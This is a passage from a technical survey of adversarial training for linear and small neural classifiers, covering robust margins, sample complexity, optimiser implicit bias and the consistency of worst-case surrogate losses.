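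Most of the training margin in this example does not come from a difference between the classes. If μ is zero, so that the labels are noise, the same equations still give a training margin of 1.03. With twice as many features as examples, some direction separates the sample with a large margin whatever the labels are. Adding examples cannot increase the largest training margin, because each one adds a constraint. An unusually large margin can therefore be a sign of too little data.

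Euclidean adversarial training does not improve accuracy on new data as long as the training data are robustly separable, because it gives the same direction as the support vector machine at every such radius. Accuracy improves once the radius exceeds the largest margin. In the example, as the radius rises from 1.29 towards 1.73, the direction turns towards the mean of yx, the training margin falls, and accuracy on new data rises from about 68% to about 72%. Robust accuracy at any fixed test radius also rises.

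In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's experiments with ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, a larger training radius lowered accuracy on clean new data throughout the robustly separable range. Beyond that range, accuracy rose and then fell. Their class means had 400 random Gaussian entries, so the signal was spread over many features. ℓ∞ training drops weak features, and here it probably discarded useful information. Simulations averaged over 100 runs matched the theory almost perfectly.

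Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, study a version in which each example has its own Euclidean attack radius cᵢ:

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 + cᵢ‖w‖₂ for every training example

Gradient descent provably converges to this solution's direction at a logarithmic rate, for almost every data set on which the solution exists. If the adversary can move every point by up to the same distance, the direction is again that of the support vector machine. Unequal limits can change the direction. For example, if the data points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) and the adversary can move only the farther point, by up to 0.3, that point becomes the critical one and the best direction changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1).

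Their evidence on Gaussian data comes from a simulation with 100 examples and 40 features, in which they perturbed 40% of the examples and averaged over 20 runs. They refer to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi for an exact analysis. Their classifier had a lower error than the ordinary maximum-margin separator when the perturbations were large, and about the same error when they were small. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it is given how far each example may have moved. They also measured ordinary generalisation error, so the results are evidence about learning from corrupted data more than about resisting attacks on new examples.

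### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gives an early lower bound on the number of examples any learning algorithm needs for robust accuracy. It assumes two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ is drawn at random. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate of θ. If no coordinate of that estimate exceeds c in absolute value, an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each coordinate by up to c can subtract the estimate from every new positive example and add it to every negative one. This removes everything the learner knows about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of the result, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy in this kind of model, but robust accuracy requires on the order of √d examples, where d is the dimension of the data.

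Gaussian classes overlap, which leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the overlap. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, remove it by assuming that some linear classifier has no robust errors at all. Their bounds depend on ρ, the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the Euclidean margin of the whole distribution. For ordinary accuracy they cite a classical result by Vapnik, in which the dimension does not appear:

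expected error of the hard-margin support vector machine ≤ constant · ρ²/n

Robust error can be much higher. For any attack radius, any sample size and any learning algorithm, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a distribution with bounded ρ on which

expected robust error ≥ constant · d/n

The lower bound covers every attack norm except ℓ1. It also applies to the maximum-margin rule, so on such data the rule's robust error can be about d times its ordinary error.

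In the hard distributions, the attack radius equals the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves on the whole distribution, so only one hyperplane has no robust errors. Finding it requires examples very close to the edges of both classes, and the number of examples required grows with d. Ordinary accuracy is easier to achieve because any hyperplane in the gap between the classes separates them.

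Under a Euclidean attack, the largest margin on a sample is at least as large as the largest margin on the whole distribution, because the sample has fewer points to separate. The maximum-margin separator therefore withstands the attack on every training example, but it can still fail on new ones, and nothing in the training data reveals this.

Guarantees on robust error are better when the attack radius is well below the gap between the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues run the adversarial perceptron, the same kind of rule that Charles and colleagues analysed, once through the training set. Its expected robust error is at most of order ρ_c²/n, where n is the number of training examples and ρ_c is the diameter of the data enlarged by all allowed perturbations, divided by the robust margin that remains. This is plausible because the perceptron's mistake bound limits the total number of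 robust mistakes to a fixed number, so the average per example must shrink like 1/n.

ρ_c² grows rapidly as the attack radius approaches the margin. For data with a Euclidean diameter of 10 and a margin of 1, ρ² is 100. Under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, ρ_c² is 484, about five times as large. At a radius of 0.9 it is nearly 14,000, and it goes to infinity as the radius approaches 1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this upper bound as independent of the dimension, but for ℓ∞ attacks that holds only if c shrinks like 1/√d or the robust margin grows with d. The cube of allowed perturbations around a single example has a Euclidean diameter of 2c√d, so ρ_c² is at least 4c²d divided by the squared robust margin.

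They also prove a version for kernel classifiers, with the diameter and robust margin measured in feature space. Finding the worst input perturbation is a harder optimisation problem with kernels. They leave a matching lower bound to future work.

### Attacks aimed at the signal

Adversarial training can produce lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a simple model. The first coordinate of each example is y·s, where y is the label (±1) and s is a positive constant, so its sign always reveals the label. The other d − 1 coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than s, so the correct label never changes. The ideal classifier uses only the first coordinate and makes no errors, even under attack.

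With fewer than d − 1 examples, the noise coordinates can separate the training set by themselves. Let v be the unit direction within them that does so with the largest margin, and call that margin g. It is roughly √(d/n), so it is large when examples are scarce. Training with attack radius c moves every example a distance c towards the boundary along the first coordinate, which reduces the signal from s to s − c but leaves the noise untouched. The robust maximum-margin direction is therefore

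w ∝ (s − c, g·v)

A larger training radius reduces the weight on the only useful feature. If an attacker then moves new examples by up to a, the robust error is

P(Z < −(s − c)(s − a) / g)

which always increases with c. The best training radius in this model is zero, whatever attack the classifier will face.

Clarysse and colleagues' simulations used models with s = 6, and they compared clean training with adversarial training at radius 4.5. Putting g = √(d/n) into the formula gives these estimates for 10,000 features and a test attack of 4.5:

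| Training examples | Euclidean training margin, clean training | Robust error, clean training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8 | **0.2%** | 24% |
| 200 | 9.3 | **10%** | 38% |
| 20 | 23.2 | **34%** | 46% |

As the number of examples falls, the training margin more than triples, while the robust error of clean training rises from almost zero to a third. Adversarial training does the most harm in the middle row. With only 20 examples, clean training also fails to find the signal, so there is less accuracy to lose.

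The failure is even clearer when we measure the training margin in terms of the attack. With 200 examples, the cleanly trained classifier mislabels a training example only after the first coordinate shifts by at least 14. Adversarial training raises this to 39. But the correct label changes after a shift of 6, so the adversarially trained classifier gets its large margin by making little use of the signal.

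Whether a larger training margin makes the classifier more robust on new data depends on the attack's shape. Training against an ℓ∞ attack penalises weight on every coordinate and removes many weak noise features, whereas training against an attack on the signal coordinate penalises only the feature the classifier should use. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓ1 attacks, which concentrate on the coordinate with the largest weight. They conjecture that other classifiers that fit the training data perfectly can fail in the same way.

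Their image experiments use attacks that visibly remove information about the object. In one set, they pasted water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and trained a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3, or apply motion blur to it. In another set, the attacker could place a black 2 × 2 mask anywhere on a CIFAR10 image.

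In all three cases, adversarial training raised robust error with few training images and lowered it with enough. Under the lighting attack, it raised the error below about 200 images. Under motion blur, it raised the error with 20 images but lowered it with 50. The networks became slightly less likely to change their prediction under attack but made many more errors on unperturbed images. Early stopping did not remove the effect. In the mask experiments, training against a weaker, approximate attack worked better than searching every mask position, as the theory would suggest.

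These results support the mechanism outside linear models, and the comparison looks reasonably fair, because Clarysse and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight penalty for each experiment by robust error on held-out data. On CIFAR10, however, they repeated the training on the same random subset of images at each sample size, so the reported variation leaves out differences between subsets, which could be large with so few images. The experiments also provide little evidence about small ℓ∞ perturbations, which leave the object fully visible.

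### When the optimiser's norm conflicts with the attack's norm

Many classifiers can withstand every allowed attack on the same training set but perform very differently on new data. Yin and colleagues analyse this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. The higher it is, the more performance can drop between the training data and new data.

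They show that an ℓ∞ attack never lowers this complexity. The attack subtracts c‖w‖₁ from every score. When one fits random signs, this contributes c‖w‖₁ times the average sign, which is typically of size 1/√n. The extra complexity therefore depends on how large ‖w‖₁ can be:

- if ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, it is of order cW/√n
- if ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, it is of order cW√d/√n

The factor √d appears because weights with a given ℓ2 norm have their largest ℓ1 norm when they are spread evenly over all features. For a 784-pixel image, √d is 28. Yin and colleagues prove that some growth with the dimension is unavoidable when the weights are bounded in any ℓp norm except ℓ1. In their experiments, ℓ1 regularisation could reduce the adversarial generalisation error, and the gap between training and test performance grew with the number of features.

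That seems to recommend ℓ1 regularisation against every ℓ∞ attack, but W need not be the same in the two cases. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* compares the bounds when each norm is just large enough to include the true weights. If 4 of 512 true weights equal 1 and the rest are zero, the attack contributes a term proportional to 4c under an ℓ1 bound and about 45c under a Euclidean bound. If all 512 weights equal 1, both terms are 512c. Together with the part of the bound that does not involve the attack, this gives the following predictions for ℓ∞ attacks:

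| True weights | Inputs | Better norm, no attack | Better norm, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | similar | ℓ1 |
| Sparse | Dense | ℓ1 | ℓ1 |
| Dense | Sparse | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Dense | Dense | similar | similar |

Here "sparse" means that most entries are zero. An ℓ∞ attack therefore favours ℓ1 most clearly when only a few features determine the label.

If the objective contains no regulariser, the optimiser determines which norm of the weights is minimised. The same paper proves that steepest descent in any ℓr norm, with infinitesimal steps on the worst-case exponential loss, converges to a solution with the smallest ‖w‖r that meets the constraints of Li and colleagues' robust support vector machine. Gradient descent is the case r = 2. It is poorly matched to an ℓ∞ attack when the true weights are sparse, because it minimises the ℓ2 norm even if that spreads the weight over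 many features. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, is the case r = 1 and minimises the ℓ1 norm, which is the dual of the attack's norm. The mismatch fades as c approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin, where every optimiser in this family converges to the same direction, apart from ties.

Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. If we write each weight as u² − v² and run gradient descent on u and v, the classifier remains linear in its input. But the squared length of (u, v) is at least ‖w‖₁, with equality when every feature has u = 0 or v = 0, so favouring short parameter vectors means favouring a small ℓ1 norm. The proof is slightly weaker here because it shows convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions.

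Simulations with 512 features support the general claim. With sparse true weights, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent on clean data, and its advantage grew under attack. With dense weights and inputs, the two methods performed about equally on clean data. Under attack, they differed by more than 20 percentage points when there were few training examples, although the bounds had predicted similar performance. The bounds therefore help identify which problems are hard, but they don't reliably predict how two optimisers will compare.

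The paper also compares optimisers on small neural networks that distinguish 2s from 7s in MNIST. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, gradient descent and a variant that uses only the gradient's signs both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The sign-based method was 4.1 points better on attacked test images, averaged over three runs. On convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, so knowing the attack's norm is not enough to choose the optimiser for a neural network.

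Upper bounds can be loose, so an exact calculation is useful. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) provide one in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They assume Gaussian inputs whose labels come from a linear rule, possibly with noise, and add an explicit penalty to the worst-case loss. They divide robust error into ordinary errors and correct predictions that an attack can overturn.

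With unit variance in every direction, new inputs have the same distribution of Euclidean distances from any boundary through the origin. About 38% are within 0.5 of the boundary, whatever the training margin was. Regularisation cannot change that share, but it can change how many inputs an ℓ∞ attack can move across the boundary. An attack of size c can do this to inputs up to c‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ away, so a sparser w leaves fewer inputs vulnerable. However, w also has to stay close to the true direction, which limits how sparse it should be.

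Vilucchio and colleagues find that penalising the dual of the attack's norm can make a classifier significantly more robust and more accurate than other penalties do. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack grows. These results agree with the simulations of different optimisers. They are stronger evidence than the bounds because the formulas give the error itself, though only for this Gaussian model.

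### Does a low worst-case loss imply a low robust error?

Even with unlimited data, adversarial training may not minimise the robust error rate, which is the share of examples that an attack can make the classifier get wrong. This rate is too hard to minimise directly, so adversarial training minimises a convex loss instead. A loss is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data also minimises the error rate. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses are consistent for ordinary classification when any function can serve as the classifier, but their worst-case versions are not consistent for robust classification.

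Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies guarantees that bound a classifier's excess robust error by an increasing function of its excess worst-case loss. Zhong proves that if such a guarantee holds for every distribution, the function must be at least 1/2 everywhere, even when the excess loss is zero. The theorem covers all the usual convex losses and any family of classifiers that contains the zero function and can robustly assign at least one input to either class. Zhong credits the first result of this kind, for linear classifiers, to Bao, Scott and Sugiyama.

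The 1/2 can be explained with an input whose label is a coin flip. The most robust classifier keeps its boundary out of the attacker's reach and has an error rate of 1/2. A convex worst-case loss is lowest at a score of zero, because favouring one label raises the loss on the other by at least as much as it lowers the loss on the first. Classifiers with scores close to zero and a boundary within reach have almost the minimum loss, but an attacker can make them wrong every time.

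Adversarial training can also fail without random labels. Suppose each point of the two-point data set has probability one half, the boundary must pass through the origin, and the Euclidean attack radius is 0.65. This radius exceeds 0.625, the length of the average example, so w = 0 minimises the worst-case hinge, logistic and exponential losses. That classifier is useless, whereas the direction (1, 1) would protect half of the data, because it puts the farther point 0.707 from the boundary. Training on more examples would not change this result.

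Some positive results need extra assumptions about the data. Zhong's guarantee for the worst-case hinge loss assumes that no label is too close to a coin flip, meaning that the label's probability differs from 1/2 by at least β for almost every input. Excess robust error is then at most a multiple of the excess loss, and the multiple grows like 1/β for small β. The guarantee is useful only if the minimisability gap is also small. This gap is the amount by which the best single classifier's loss exceeds the average loss if one could choose a different classifier for each input. The two-point example has no label noise, but its gap is 1/2, because the best single classifier has an average hinge loss of 1, while a separate classifier for the farther point could bring that point's loss to zero. The guarantee doesn't rule anything out in this example, because no classifier's robust error exceeds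 the best one's by more than 1/2 anyway. Robustly separable data have no such gap if the weights may be large enough, because one classifier can bring the loss on every input to zero.

Other work changes the loss. Zhong gives a guarantee for the worst-case version of the non-convex ramp loss without assuming anything about label noise, though it still requires a small gap. A non-convex loss is not enough by itself, because Zhong's negative theorem also covers a worst-case loss based on the sigmoid, a non-convex S-shaped curve.

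Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, avoids the negative result with a loss that becomes sharper as data accumulate. The method fixes ‖w‖p = 1, so y·wᵀx is the signed distance from the boundary in the attack's norm, and minimises

mean of Q((y·wᵀx − c) / h)

where Q falls smoothly from 1 to 0, like a reversed sigmoid. For small h this is almost exactly the share of examples whose distance is below c. The width h shrinks to zero as n grows, and fixing the length of w excludes the zero classifier, which Zhong's theorem requires.

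Dohmatob also assumes that no direction puts much probability into a very thin band of distances. Otherwise many examples could lie almost exactly at distance c, where the smooth loss and the true error rate disagree. The assumption holds, for instance, if each class has a probability density. With a suitable h, the excess robust error is then at most of order

√(d log n / n)

at every attack radius. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate for ordinary linear classification without stronger assumptions. Dohmatob does not assume separable data or low label noise, but convergence is slower than the 1/n rate for well-separated classes.

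The excess is relative to the best linear classifier, which may itself have a high robust error. In the two-point example with c = 0.65 and a small h, Dohmatob's loss is lowest near (1, 1), so minimising it gives a classifier that is robust at one point but not the other. Dropping convexity makes training harder, and existing optimisers are guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Dohmatob reports that this point was also the global minimum in every experiment, but does not prove that it always is.
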